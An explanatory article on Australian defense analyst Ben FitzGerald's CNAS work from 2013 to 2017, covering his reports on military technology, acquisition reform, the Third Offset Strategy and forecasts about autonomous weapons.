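# Ben FitzGerald on defense technology, autonomy and military AI, 2013–2017

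## Ben FitzGerald's career and the defense debate he joined

Ben FitzGerald is an Australian specialist in how armed forces buy and use technology. From September 2013 until the spring of 2017, he ran the program on technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank in Washington. Most of his published work dates from those years. He usually wrote about why the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) was losing its technological lead over rivals and how that related to the way it buys equipment. He mentioned artificial intelligence mostly as one of many technologies the Pentagon wanted.

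### From software firms to the Pentagon

FitzGerald started in the computer industry, at Unisys, Rational Software and IBM. According to the Lowy Institute's profile page, *Ben FitzGerald*, his clients at these companies included defense and signals intelligence agencies, which he helped match their technology to their goals. He then worked for Noetic, a privately owned strategy consultancy, and moved from Australia to the United States to set up its first foreign business. He had probably done so by 2007, since CNAS's *Ben FitzGerald* lists export awards from the Australian Capital Territory for his work at the firm in 2007, 2008 and 2011.

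Noetic's American clients included the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Marine Corps and the United Nations. FitzGerald designed and ran war games for them, in which players act out a conflict to see where their plans fail. Participants ranged from staff officers to four-star generals. He also led NeXTech, a Pentagon project on the military consequences of emerging technologies, and used its findings in his first CNAS report.

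FitzGerald left CNAS to join the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, then under Senator John McCain, to work on acquisition policy and the defense industry. Urwitz (2017), in *CNAS Senior Fellow Ben FitzGerald Named Professional Staff Member*, announced the move on March 24, 2017. Demarest (2023), in *Ben FitzGerald named CEO at software specialist Rebellion Defense*, dates his time as the Pentagon's executive director for strategy, data and design to 2018–2019. In that post, within the office for acquisition and sustainment, he led a reorganization of the department's buying bureaucracy. Inside Defense reported that he left in January 2019 to become a partner in the investment firm Lupa, where he handled security-related technology investments. Two months later he also returned to CNAS as an adjunct fellow.

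FitzGerald came to Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military, through Lupa's work. According to Rebellion Defense's *Ben FitzGerald*, he first invested in the company in 2019 and was its executive chair from May through December 2023. He became chief executive at the start of 2024 and still held the job in April 2025, when the company announced a larger Navy contract for target-recognition software (Rebellion Defense, 2025). By 2026 the chief executive was Shu Chowdhury.

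FitzGerald wrote nearly all of the reports before he held any US government post that his biographies mention, so they are proposals from someone who knew the Pentagon as a contractor knows a client. He got the chance to work on its organization from inside only later.

### Acquisition and the three offset strategies

The Pentagon uses "acquisition" to mean the whole process of setting requirements for equipment, paying for its development, testing it and buying it. People in Washington have complained about this process for decades. In CNAS's *Future Foundry* (2016), FitzGerald and two co-authors counted almost one reform attempt a year since the Packard Commission's 1986 presidential review of defense management. They saw little improvement and blamed weak political will and poor execution, not a lack of proposals.

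The other half of the debate was about the purpose of these purchases. An offset strategy is a plan to cancel an opponent's military advantage, typically larger numbers, with a different kind of advantage, typically technological. The best short history from FitzGerald's own circle is *While We Can*, by his CNAS colleague Shawn Brimley (2015). Brimley describes the first offset as a response to the size of the Soviet army. In the early Cold War, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 active army divisions and could mobilize at least 125 more within a month. The US Army and Marine Corps together had the equivalent of about 29. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that matching the Soviet army would strain the American economy, which he regarded as an asset in the contest with Moscow. His "New Look" policy of 1953 relied instead on nuclear weapons, in which the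 United States was far ahead.

That worked for as long as the nuclear lead lasted. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up, and it still had about a threefold advantage in conventional weapons. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, and William Perry, his head of research and engineering, turned to guided weapons as a new way to make up for numbers. The farther an unguided shell or bomb travels, the more likely it is to miss, so for most of history commanders had to mass their forces to be sure of hitting anything. A guided weapon corrects its course after launch and is about as accurate at long range as at short. With sensors good enough to find targets, a smaller force could expect to stop a much larger one. The Pentagon therefore put its money into guided munitions, surveillance, stealth aircraft and satellites. The 1991 Gulf War publicly demonstrated this second offset, even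 though guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the American munitions used there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the share was nearly 65 percent.

By then the lead was already leaking away, because other countries, and some armed groups, had begun to acquire guided weapons of their own. The Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon launched in 2014, was the attempt to get ahead again, with the emphasis on robotics, autonomy and AI. (The numbering is recent. Brimley could still write in 2015 that analysts "have begun" to speak of a first and a second offset.)

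The third offset popularized the term "autonomy", which people often use loosely. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. A drone is an aircraft with no person aboard, but that alone does not make it autonomous, since pilots on the ground fly most drones by remote control. Two weapons in Brimley's history, both from 1943, show the difference. German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with glide bombs remotely controlled by radio. That same year, German submarines fired torpedoes that homed in on the sound of a ship without anyone steering them. The torpedoes were autonomous only in steering, because a crew still chose to fire them at a convoy.

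Modern aircraft combine remote control and autonomy. A drone may hold its own course and altitude while a person many miles away decides whether it fires, so it makes little sense to ask whether a machine is autonomous without naming the task. Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues (2018) also distinguish the two in *Building the Future Force*. They describe a surge in drone use during the 2000s, followed late in that decade by software good enough for "early forms of autonomous operation".

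### The program at CNAS

CNAS publishes research on defense and foreign policy, and its people move in and out of government. Michèle Flournoy, who co-founded CNAS and was its chief executive for most of FitzGerald's time there, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 2009 to 2012. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the opinions in its reports are those of the people who wrote them.

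FitzGerald's program was new when he arrived. CNAS's *Center for New American Security Establishes New Program on Technology* (2013), published that October, describes its remit as the intersection of strategy, technology and business. The program took over existing work on cybersecurity and internet freedom and added manufacturing, innovation, and the effect of technology on the people who make and carry out strategy. The announcement does not mention AI by name. The first two adjunct fellows were Bob Butler, who had been the Pentagon's first deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, and Peter Levin, a technology entrepreneur and former chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The program's first report, *Game Changers*, on technologies that might upset the US military lead, came out on September 27, less than four weeks after FitzGerald started.

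Three larger projects followed, each growing out of the one before. Creative Disruption examined why the defense industry was drifting away from what the Pentagon needed. It ran for some months as a task force, with working groups, interviews and surveys, and ended in June 2014 with a report by FitzGerald and the research associate Kelley Sayler. Beyond Offset then took up the Pentagon's attempt to restore its lead. CNAS's *Beyond Offset* names Brimley and FitzGerald as co-directors and describes the aim as building a "community-of-interest" around defense technology strategy. The project involved discussion as much as research, and included a series of opinion pieces on the website War on the Rocks and a meeting in January 2015 on what the third offset would mean for American allies.

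The last of the three, Future Foundry, began in April 2016. It examined how the Pentagon could work with a wider range of companies, and its final report appeared that December, timed for the incoming administration. FitzGerald wrote it with Alexandra Sander and Jacqueline Parziale, researchers in his program. CNAS (2016) presented it as the product of the two earlier projects, the first on the industry's troubles and the second on the Pentagon's response. Over the three projects, the focus narrowed steadily from technologies that might change war to the Pentagon, which would have to buy them.

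Proliferated Drones was somewhat separate from this sequence. It dealt with the spread of drones to more countries and armed groups, as did a survey experiment that FitzGerald published in 2017 with Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

He also wrote or co-wrote several shorter papers:

- *Process Over Platforms* concerned advanced manufacturing, and presented it as grounds for a "paradigm shift" in acquisition.
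- *Digital Theaters* made the case for decentralizing the command and control of cyber operations.
- *Open Source Software and the Department of Defense* took up the military's use of software whose code anyone may inspect and modify.
- *12 Months In – 8 Months Left* assessed the innovation agenda of Ashton Carter, secretary of defense from 2015.

Acquisition specialists noticed at least some of this work. *Major Defense Reports*, a reading list from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, includes *Creative Disruption*, *Future Foundry* and a companion paper by FitzGerald and Sander, *Leveraging Commercial Technology*. Being listed is a modest kind of influence and does not show that anyone at the Pentagon carried out the proposals.

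### Industry's part in the projects

People from the defense industry helped lead this work. William Lynn, who had been deputy secretary of defense from 2009 to 2011, co-chaired all three of the larger projects. During Beyond Offset he was chief executive of Finmeccanica North America, the American arm of an Italian defense group, and ran DRS Technologies, a defense electronics company. He co-chaired Creative Disruption with James Stavridis, a retired admiral (CNAS, 2014), Beyond Offset with Flournoy, and Future Foundry with Sean O'Keefe, a former head of NASA and of Airbus Group Inc. who by then held a chair at Syracuse University.

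The Future Foundry task force, as CNAS listed it, included executives from the defense contractors Textron and Leidos, the chipmaker Qualcomm, a satellite-imaging startup, an investment bank and the media company 21st Century Fox. This mix fits the project's purpose of bringing the Pentagon together with firms other than its usual suppliers.

There is less evidence about funding. In his 2015 paper, Brimley thanked DRS Technologies for funding several working groups of experts, whose discussions had helped him decide what to cover. He gave no sum, and he wrote that the views were his alone. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, an entry in a database run by a conservative research group, puts the whole organization's income between 2019 and 2023 at $6,665,000 from Pentagon contractors and $3,985,000 from the US government. FitzGerald had given up the program before then, so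 these figures don't show who paid for his reports. People from companies with a stake in acquisition policy did, however, advise on reports about it. *Creative Disruption* ended with recommendations for defense businesses as well as for the Pentagon.

### Work, Brimley and Scharre

Three colleagues wrote about robotics and AI more directly than FitzGerald did, and their views are easily mistaken for his. Robert Work was chief executive of CNAS until he became deputy secretary of defense in the spring of 2014. Shortly before that, he and Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, forecasting a form of warfare in which "uninhabited and autonomous systems play central roles". Flournoy later called the paper the intellectual foundation of the Third Offset Strategy, which Work later ran from the Pentagon. FitzGerald did not co-write the paper, and his own later writing on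 the third offset was partly critical.

Brimley's work is harder to separate from FitzGerald's. He was director of studies at CNAS, wrote *Game Changers* with FitzGerald and Sayler, and ran Beyond Offset with FitzGerald. But Brimley alone wrote *While We Can*, the fullest case for a third offset to come out of CNAS in that period. FitzGerald was one of five people who reviewed the draft.

Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon planner, led a separate CNAS initiative on the future of warfare, where the center did much of its research on robotics, autonomy and AI. He took over FitzGerald's program in July 2017. In *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program*, Urwitz (2017) put artificial intelligence first and autonomy second among the subjects the program would now pursue, and announced a new adjunct fellow, Gregory Allen, to work on AI and international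 security. The program's reputation for work on AI therefore comes more from Scharre's years than from FitzGerald's.

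## Two reports on a shrinking US lead: Game Changers and Creative Disruption

FitzGerald's first two large reports for CNAS came out about eight months apart. Both grew from a worry that other countries were catching up with American military technology while the US government was acting as if they weren't. *Game Changers* (FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley, 2013) covered technologies that might upset the military balance. *Creative Disruption* (FitzGerald and Sayler, June 2014) covered the companies and rules through which the Pentagon gets its technology.

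Scott Cheney-Peters, a US Navy reserve officer, and Przemyslaw Krajewski, a Polish blogger, reviewed *Game Changers* the following month for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), a forum on naval affairs. Their review explains the argument well and also criticizes it. Since the Second World War the United States has relied on better equipment more than on numbers, so it loses a great deal if the quality gap closes. Globalization was closing that gap by giving rivals and armed groups easier access to advanced technology. FitzGerald and his co-authors added a less obvious reason for complacency. A revolutionary weapon is worth less to the strongest power than to a weaker one, so the strongest has less incentive to develop it.

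Cheney-Peters accepted most of this but thought it made diffusion sound too easy. Nuclear weapons, for instance, still need scarce materials and expertise, no matter how freely information moves.

### The war games behind Game Changers

The report drew on NeXTech, the Pentagon project on emerging technologies that FitzGerald had worked on before he joined CNAS. Accounts differ slightly on who ran it. Roth (2018) writes in *Everywhere man*, an Army magazine profile of the writer P.W. Singer, that the Rapid Reaction Technology Office, part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the project and that the Pentagon hired Noetic to do the work. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who took part in more than one of the project's games, names Noetic as the host of one game and Singer as its director in *Pain Rays and Robot Swarms* (2013). The Lowy Institute's profile credits FitzGerald with leading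 NeXTech as a whole. FitzGerald most likely managed the project for Noetic while Singer directed the games. CNAS became involved only afterwards, when it published a report that used the findings.

The dates are also inconsistent. Roth puts the contract in 2009 and wrongly treats the project as finished that year. *Questioning the Future of Technological Warfare* (Daily Nexus, 2013), by a student who was an intern at Noetic, places the fourth game in Annapolis on March 27 and 28, 2013.

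NeXTech began with research among scientists, engineers, investors, military leaders and futurists. The organizers wanted to find technologies like the computer in 1980, which already existed but was not yet recognized as transforming the world. They chose biotechnology, energy, materials, hardware and software. Players then tried out technologies in these areas in scenarios ranging from high-intensity war to an embassy evacuation or an earthquake. They considered how American forces might use each technology and how a drug cartel, a terrorist group or a mid-tier military might use it against them. Singer told Roth that ordinary exercises too often serve to justify equipment the military has already decided to buy.

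The Annapolis game dealt with ethics, policy and law. Its four scenarios were a naval blockade of disputed islands, an assault to drive an invader out of an allied country, a rogue state's weapons program and a terrorist attack on a city. In the islands scenario, players considered "smart mines" that would attack only enemy ships inside a security zone. Lin reports that the players could not be confident enough that a damaged mine would spare a fishing boat. Small sabotage robots raised a related problem, because if one malfunctioned and hurt a child, the blame might fall on the manufacturer, the commanding officer or even the president.

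Games like these are good for finding difficulties that planners have overlooked, but they don't provide probabilities. Lin wrote that the organizers meant to start a conversation, not to anticipate every case. *Game Changers* rests on structured expert discussion, so its claims about the future deserve about as much confidence as such discussion does.

### What makes a technology a game changer

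FitzGerald and his co-authors did not think that a machine could change warfare by itself. Their test has a core of three elements: the technology, a concept for using it, and a relevant problem for it to solve. Four conditions must also converge:

- **Congruence** seems to mean that the three core elements fit together.
- **Perspectives** is harder to pin down. It may refer to the point that the same weapon is worth more to a weak power than to a dominant one.
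- **Societal values and organizational culture** determine whether a country and its armed forces will accept the technology.
- **Time** matters because a technology can be game-changing only for a short period.

Their main example was Blitzkrieg, the German way of fighting that defeated France in 1940. The technology was fast tanks, aircraft and two-way radios. The concept was a form of maneuver warfare that combined them, and the problem was an opponent behind strong fixed defenses, most famously the Maginot Line. Because the technology and the concept suited the problem, France's expensive defenses lost most of their value.

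FitzGerald and colleagues used the aircraft carrier as a counterexample. A country that acquires its first carrier today gets a powerful ship and can copy an established way of using it. They allowed that this might be disruptive, or might sharpen the competition to project power overseas, but they did not consider it "fundamentally game changing". This is probably because of the time condition, as carriers transformed naval war decades ago and every major navy has had time to adjust.

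The Active Denial System, a weapon from the Annapolis game, fits the condition about values well, although Lin told its story. It uses a microwave-like beam to cause unbearable pain that makes people flee. The technology existed, soldiers at checkpoints had an obvious problem for it to solve, and the concept was simply to use it in the gap "between shouting and shooting". Yet by 2013 the United States had spent over $100 million on the system and never used it in a conflict. Aiming it at a crowd would probably break the rule against targeting civilians, and adversaries had described it as cooking people alive.

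Cheney-Peters recommended the report as a primer, and disclosed that it cited an article of his on 3D printing, but he called its framework "somewhat muddled". He found unexplained terms and diagrams that did not match the text, and he wanted to hear more about "perspectives" and "congruence". The Blitzkrieg example mostly answers him on congruence. He was right about perspectives, because readers have to guess what the term means, and two analysts who guess differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon. The test is also much easier to apply to 1940 than to the future, because nobody can know in advance whether a good concept will be developed in time.

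Krajewski's more basic objection was that technology can't explain why one side won if both sides had it. Germany's opponents had invented tanks, aircraft and radio, he wrote, and knew them well. He credited Germany's success to a tactical concept it had refined through many exercises, and quoted the historian Williamson Murray on the concept's roots in the battles of the First World War. He made the same argument about carriers, which might change the game again if an adversary combined them with a new concept of operation. He also pointed to NATO's Cold War cruise missiles, rocket launchers and strike aircraft, which mattered because planners combined them with a concept for cutting off the Soviet front line from its reinforcements.

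*Game Changers* already makes part of Krajewski's point. It includes a concept among its three core elements and describes anything, "a stone or a drone", as only a tool for a task. Hardware still matters, because without tanks and radios the Germans would have had nothing to build their concept around. But Krajewski was right about the emphasis, since FitzGerald and his co-authors defined a game changer as a combination of elements and then looked for technologies.

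### Five technologies and three recommendations

The five technologies assessed in *Game Changers* correspond closely to NeXTech's five areas. Estes (2013) reprinted passages in the Gizmodo article *In the Future, Wars Will Be Fought with Lasers and Robots* that give a fair idea of the report's predictions for each.

With additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, troops could modify their own equipment. The Army's mobile labs in Afghanistan had already improved flashlights and power attachments for radar. Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves. Lasers would hit a target instantly and could keep firing almost without limit, while microwaves could destroy the electronics in a whole area. *Game Changers* counted networks of connected sensors as cyber capabilities, along with attacks, and suggested that such networks might help commanders manage large numbers of autonomous systems. Human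 performance modification means improving people beyond their normal abilities, for instance in intelligence or night vision. The Pentagon was uneasy about it, and *Game Changers* reported signs that some other countries were less uneasy.

The fifth was autonomous systems, where they applied their own test most seriously. They wrote that militaries might need "more contentious concepts of operation", including fully autonomous surveillance or even combat missions, to realize the full potential of these machines. They were describing what would make the technology decisive, not recommending that anyone build such weapons. In the nearer term, they expected a modest change. Armies would use more ground robots for basic tasks, perhaps building on the bomb-disposal robots of Iraq and Afghanistan, because personnel costs were rising and battlefields were becoming deadlier. The list had no separate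 entry for AI.

*Game Changers* ended with three recommendations:

- Congress should require the Pentagon to report every year on research and development across the whole department.
- The Pentagon should create a standing task force on next-generation technology.
- It should begin a series of war games, lasting several years, on how technological advances may alter military competition.

Only the war games would directly produce concepts of operation, so the other two recommendations don't answer Krajewski's criticism. War games were also the kind of work sold by Noetic, FitzGerald's former firm, and he believed in the method as someone who had made a living from it.

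Krajewski's own remedy was to give more influence to tactically minded officers with a basic understanding of technology. Others have since come to similar views. An undated Hoover Institution essay puts more weight on how fast a military can adapt to new technologies than on any one "game changing" technology. National Defense University's *Critical Technology Areas Part 2* calls for technical literacy to become a core competency across the armed forces.

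FitzGerald was moving in this direction by the time of his second report. In a June 2014 press interview, which Strategic Study India (2014) reposted, he asked whether the American advantage would come from technology at all, or from "our strategy, in our concepts of operations, in our training".

### The Creative Disruption task force and its surveys

The question followed from a point that *Game Changers* had touched on only briefly, which is that if commercial firms develop most of the technology that matters in war, anyone can buy it. Cheney-Peters had noticed that this is awkward for the Pentagon because civilian customers are usually the better market, so companies stop short of what soldiers need and the military has to close the gap itself.

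CNAS set up a task force on the subject in January 2014. CNAS (2014) announced a steering committee that included senior executives from BAE Systems, Textron Systems, AgustaWestland and Airbus Group, along with former senator Joseph Lieberman, a former Australian defense chief and James Murdoch of 21st Century Fox. In a press article that month, which CNAS reposted, FitzGerald said that the defense industry would soon have to find creative strategies and business models "or risk catastrophic failure".

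As part of the project, CNAS ran three surveys about the world of 2030. People from the defense industry, foreign policy and the wider private sector answered the first. CNAS's summaries give percentages but not the number of respondents, and nothing in them suggests a random sample, so the results are best read as the views of a group of interested people.

In CNAS's *#creativedisruption Survey 1 Results* (February 2014), 71 percent of respondents expected future innovation to come more from commercial technology than from purely military research. Respondents forecast that militaries would spend much more on cyber and unmanned systems, and less on crewed aircraft and ground vehicles. About 87 percent expected military spending on software to rise significantly, compared with 48 percent for hardware. In CNAS's *#CreativeDisruption Survey 2 Results* (March 2014), 81 percent believed that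 a drone would shoot down a manned fighter or bomber by 2030, and 74 percent believed that a cyberattack would measurably change the likelihood or course of a conflict. More than half thought that major militaries would fully integrate cyber and unmanned systems within ten years.

CNAS's *#CreativeDisruption Survey 3 Results* (May 2014) reported that "large majorities" also expected that by 2030 a major power would use a directed-energy weapon in combat and a major power would deploy a fully autonomous weapon.

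The first of these appears to have come true early. National Defense University (2025) reported in August of that year that Russia had "fielded and employed" directed-energy weapons, which confirms the prediction if "employed" means in combat. *Game Changers*, though, sets a standard that requires more than use. The National Defense University analysis still treats cheap defense with such weapons as a possibility that would first need heavy investment, and drones, not directed-energy weapons, offer low cost and high volume now.

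The forecast about autonomous weapons is on track to come true, but it is harder to judge. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes "initial uses of true autonomy" in the war in Ukraine. That doesn't show that a major power has deployed a fully autonomous weapon, and whether one has depends on what "fully" means. The 81 percent forecast was about shooting down manned aircraft, so the widespread use of drones in Ukraine doesn't by itself settle it either.

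### A defense market that no longer fits the Pentagon

FitzGerald and Sayler (2014), in *Creative Disruption*, wrote of a "growing disconnect" between what the Pentagon needs and what the business climate and its own acquisition system can provide. In his interview, FitzGerald explained how they thought this had come about. During the Cold War the defense industry led American innovation, and it made sense to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country. By 2014 commercial firms were driving progress in satellites, networks and cybersecurity, and many of them were abroad. The rules designed to stop technology from leaving were now making it harder for the Pentagon to get technology from outside.

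Defense companies had also lost much of their economic weight. According to the report, Apple could have bought both Boeing and Lockheed Martin with its cash on hand. *Creative Disruption on Horizon*, a July 2014 commentary in Defense News, compared the defense industry's position with that of carmakers and music studios before new technology and global competition disrupted their businesses.

FitzGerald told his interviewer that most of these problems were "of our own making", and he named bureaucracy, regulation and congressional oversight. His own surveys give little support to this explanation, and far more to the claim about commercial technology. Only 3 percent of respondents to the second CNAS survey thought that regulation would matter more to the industry in 2030 than money, technology or the security environment. In the third, respondents considered existing regulations neither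 harmful nor especially helpful. The respondents may have been wrong, and CNAS suspected that industry insiders saw the matter differently.

Respondents also doubted that reform would happen, even in the face of an existential military threat. This may be why the report has separate advice for the two sides. CNAS listed four recommendations for the Pentagon:

- develop an acquisition strategy suited to present-day security, technology and business conditions;
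- reform its structures, including the rules on acquisition and intellectual property;
- talk more to both defense and commercial firms, and give them a clear and predictable "demand signal";
- find more effective ways to collaborate internationally.

A demand signal shows what the customer will buy. Without one, a company that spends its own research money on a military product is gambling. FitzGerald wanted the government to work out which things it must pay to develop and which it can get elsewhere, and then tell industry. The interview gives laser weapons and hypersonic cruise missiles as examples of the first kind.

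FitzGerald and Sayler advised defense businesses to focus on long-term strategy and investment, and to look for opportunities in neighboring markets and abroad. They also suggested that, if reform didn't come, companies should design their products around the outdated policies. That advice is practical but in tension with a call for reform, since firms that adapt to bad rules have less reason to fight them. The emphasis on foreign partners also suited several members of the task force. BAE Systems, AgustaWestland and Airbus all had European parents, as did co-chair William Lynn's employer.

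The complaint about demand signals was still current in 2026. In the Reagan Foundation's *NSIB 2026 Panel Summaries* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego says the signal from the annual defense authorization act is still too weak for industry to invest. For its *State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), MITRE asked 1,235 people that March a broader question, whether the acquisition system allows continuous delivery of solutions from industry. More than half lacked full confidence that it does. Full confidence is a high standard for any bureaucracy, so Gallego's remark is closer to FitzGerald and Sayler's complaint.

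## The Third Offset Strategy, AI and the Future Foundry proposal

FitzGerald presented his argument about a mismatched defense market in testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee on December 1, 2015. In his written statement, *Acquisition Reform*, FitzGerald (2015) tried to explain why the Pentagon's methods had once worked so well.

FitzGerald's example was the Second Offset, when the United States faced one clear threat and needed better technology to meet it. The Pentagon had privileged access to that technology because it was the dominant funder of microprocessors, computer networking, data compression and GPS. It paid a few companies to develop weapons over many years, then used export controls to keep others from getting the results. He thought the Second Offset succeeded because the need, the access and this business model were aligned.

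FitzGerald argued that the alignment was gone by 2015, but the Pentagon still bought major weapons as if nothing had changed. Threats now ranged from near-equal powers to terrorists, and there were many more technologies to choose from. In his testimony he listed "artificial intelligence and automation" first, followed by others including big data, 3D printing, hypersonic weapons and directed energy, but he did not say what AI might do in war.

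FitzGerald used figures on purchasing power to argue that the Pentagon had gone from being "the customer" for technology to being "a customer". The Pentagon spent roughly $60 billion a year on research and development, more in real terms than in the early 1970s, but the world now spent over $1 trillion. Apple held $203 billion in cash, equal to the sum of his figures for Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

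A related figure in *Future Foundry* is less reliable. CNAS reported that worldwide research spending had grown more than ten times as fast as the Pentagon's over four decades. The Pentagon figures, $37 billion rising to $66 billion, are in 2015 dollars, but the worldwide figure implies a starting point of only about $100 billion, which looks like 1970s dollars. Adjusted for inflation, worldwide spending probably grew four- or fivefold, still much faster than the Pentagon's, so the argument holds.

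The old business model may have contributed less to the Second Offset's success than FitzGerald's testimony suggests. He told the senators that William Perry had managed the Second Offset by going around the acquisition system, and he later said that Perry considered the system no better in 1973 than in 2016.

### Using what anyone can buy

FitzGerald described four ways for the Pentagon to use commercial technology:

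- It could buy ordinary products for ordinary jobs, such as smartphones, email and small drones, and save its money for things the market will never supply, like a stealthy armed drone.
- It could build weapons in modules, so that engineers can replace commercial components as they age. He gave the F-22 fighter's outdated processor as an example of what goes wrong otherwise.
- It could have whole systems made from commercial parts. Textron had built the Scorpion jet this way without Pentagon research money, and the Air Force had made a supercomputer out of PlayStation 3 consoles.
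- It could combine commercial devices with military equipment. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had put software on Android tablets that let ground troops coordinate air strikes.

Some of these examples were weaker than others. The Air Force never bought the Scorpion, and executives from its maker were on two of FitzGerald's CNAS projects. When FitzGerald praised modular design at the hearing, the chairman, John McCain, cited the Littoral Combat Ship, a Navy vessel with interchangeable equipment, as a counterexample and called its mine-hunting module disastrous.

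FitzGerald acknowledged that commercial technology "cannot provide the U.S. with unique military advantage", because rivals can buy it too. His answer was that the advantage has to come from combining commercial products with things that only the military has. Anyone can buy an Android tablet, for example, but not everyone can use it to call in a precise strike over a secure network.

That requires companies willing to sell to the Pentagon, and FitzGerald thought many had good reason not to. Sales took years, audits were frequent, and contracts could fix both prices and profit margins. His view came partly from experience. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Acquisition Reform* (2016), he had almost gone out of business twice because stopgap budgets kept his Pentagon customers from starting new work.

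His example from robotics was Boston Dynamics, DARPA's leading robot supplier, which Google had bought. He said that the firm, like much of the driverless-car technology from DARPA's Grand Challenge races, had found "a more welcoming and sustainable home" at Google. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2017 to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank of Japan, and Hyundai of South Korea took control in 2021. FitzGerald was wrong about how stable the new home was, but his larger worry holds up well, since control of a company that American military research helped build has passed abroad.

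He offered SpaceX as a model of how cooperation could work, but wrongly told the senators that it had no interest in the military satellite launches of its rival United Launch Alliance. SpaceX had sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete for those launches. Commercial firms will tolerate a good deal of bureaucracy if the military market is large enough, so the size of the market matters at least as much as the paperwork.

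### The F-22, Uber and innovation "at the edges"

In June 2016 FitzGerald spoke at CNAS's annual conference about why change is so hard at the Pentagon. In the transcript, CNAS's *Defense Innovation* (2016), he compares the F-22 with Uber, which he believed no one had done before.

FitzGerald said Uber's real novelty was a business model that let passengers summon a car and let drivers work when they liked. The company had written new software, but the car, the smartphone and GPS already existed. The F-22, by contrast, combined stealth, extreme maneuverability and merged sensor data in one aircraft for the first time, but the Air Force bought it by decades-old methods and flew it with existing concepts of operation. It was conceived late in the Cold War and first saw combat over Syria, and the Air Force got only 187. FitzGerald asked whether it had meaningfully strengthened deterrence, and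 whether other technologies or concepts would have been a better use of the money.

The comparison clarifies what he meant by innovation, but it can't resolve those questions. Passengers' daily choices show whether an Uber ride is worth the fare, but a fighter may deter a war without ever fighting in one, so a late combat debut is weak evidence about its value. The speech is more convincing as a correction to the emphasis on hardware in *Game Changers*.

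FitzGerald was ambivalent about the new offices through which the Pentagon was trying to change. The best known was DIUx, which Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter had opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. At the December hearing, McCain had said it seemed like a "tour guide" for visiting officials. Carter relaunched and expanded it in May 2016, and FitzGerald and his CNAS colleague Loren DeJonge Schulman welcomed the move in *DIUx, Silicon Valley, and Innovation at the Pentagon* (2016). A summary of FitzGerald's commentary on Defense One credits Carter with correcting a failure early when Washington would normally prolong it.

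A month later he described DIUx as one of a series of workarounds, which included the organization for defeating roadside bombs and the special process for buying mine-resistant vehicles. He was "all for subverting the system" when speed mattered, but he asked, quoting the retired Air Force officer Dan Ward, when the workaround could become the system. He had given a practical reason for this at the hearing, where he said the Pentagon had several ways to pay for a new idea but no good way to turn a successful prototype into a large program.

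He supported the Third Offset with the same qualification. He approved of the foundations that Carter and his deputy, Robert Work, were laying in robotics, AI and human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task, and of the concepts they were developing for using these in battle. He admitted that he had doubted Carter's method of making many small bets, but said their number had persuaded him that some would last. But he thought all of it was "on the edge" and that a new administration could easily shut it down. He wanted the next secretary to move on to the core of the Pentagon, including its requirements, testing and recruitment.

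### How an optionality strategy works

Brimley had made the case for a third offset while he and FitzGerald were running Beyond Offset. Although FitzGerald had co-written *Game Changers*, by December 2016 he had abandoned the idea of a great technological leap. *Future Foundry*, which he wrote with Alexandra Sander and Jacqueline Parziale, called the costs, risk and "hubris" of depending on game-changing weapons unacceptable.

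*Future Foundry* proposed an optionality strategy. The Pentagon would invest in a wide range of capabilities, choosing each partly to cover the risks of the others. Some would be expensive, such as stealthy unmanned strike aircraft, and some cheap enough to use in large numbers, such as drone swarms. Planners would develop different concepts of operation to go with them. As threats and technologies changed, the Pentagon would drop what was failing and buy more of what worked. It would aim for an advantage "in aggregate" across the portfolio, without needing to win every contest.

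Fielding many different types of system in small numbers helps largely because it makes an opponent's planning harder. FitzGerald and his co-authors quoted a 1994 argument by John Warden, an Air Force colonel, about the F-117 stealth fighter. Warden argued that the United States had just over 60 F-117s, but every rival had to prepare for them as if there were hundreds. However, they flew within a known range of heights and speeds, so an enemy could design defenses for that range. He proposed fielding more types, perhaps ten to fifteen across air, space and information, each radically different and in small numbers. An enemy would then have to learn about all of them and find a way to counter each.

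The Diplomat's *Is This What the Pentagon’s ‘Third Offset’ Has Been Missing All Along?* (2016) illustrated the idea with the Century-series fighters of the early jet age. The F-102 failed, but the F-106 and others took over its work. The F-101, designed as an interceptor, turned out to be good at reconnaissance. Three more designs never got past the prototype stage. The United States could withstand these failures because it had other aircraft, whereas concentrating only on the F-35 would leave it few options.

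*Future Foundry* also wanted the Pentagon to stop treating all suppliers alike, and divided what it buys into four groups:

- military systems with little possible competition, such as aircraft carriers, submarines and nuclear weapons;
- military systems with real competition, such as combat aircraft and armored vehicles;
- commercial technology adapted for military use;
- purely commercial products, such as software and mobile devices.

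The Pentagon would continue long-term planning for carriers and nuclear weapons. The biggest gap was in adapted commercial technology, for which it had no dedicated policy or buying process. In *DOD needs new strategy to regain technological edge*, a news report on the full study, Carberry (2016) describes the proposed solution as an additional acquisition pathway that would move prototypes and adapted commercial products into limited production runs.

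Pentagon leaders would have to announce the new strategy within a new secretary's first 100 days and use it to push reform down through the bureaucracy. Congress would support the new pathway, remove budgetary obstacles and specify the results it wanted, but leave the methods to the Pentagon. Defense contractors would design more modular products and help smaller technology firms reach the military. If the government did nothing, industry was to adapt on its own.

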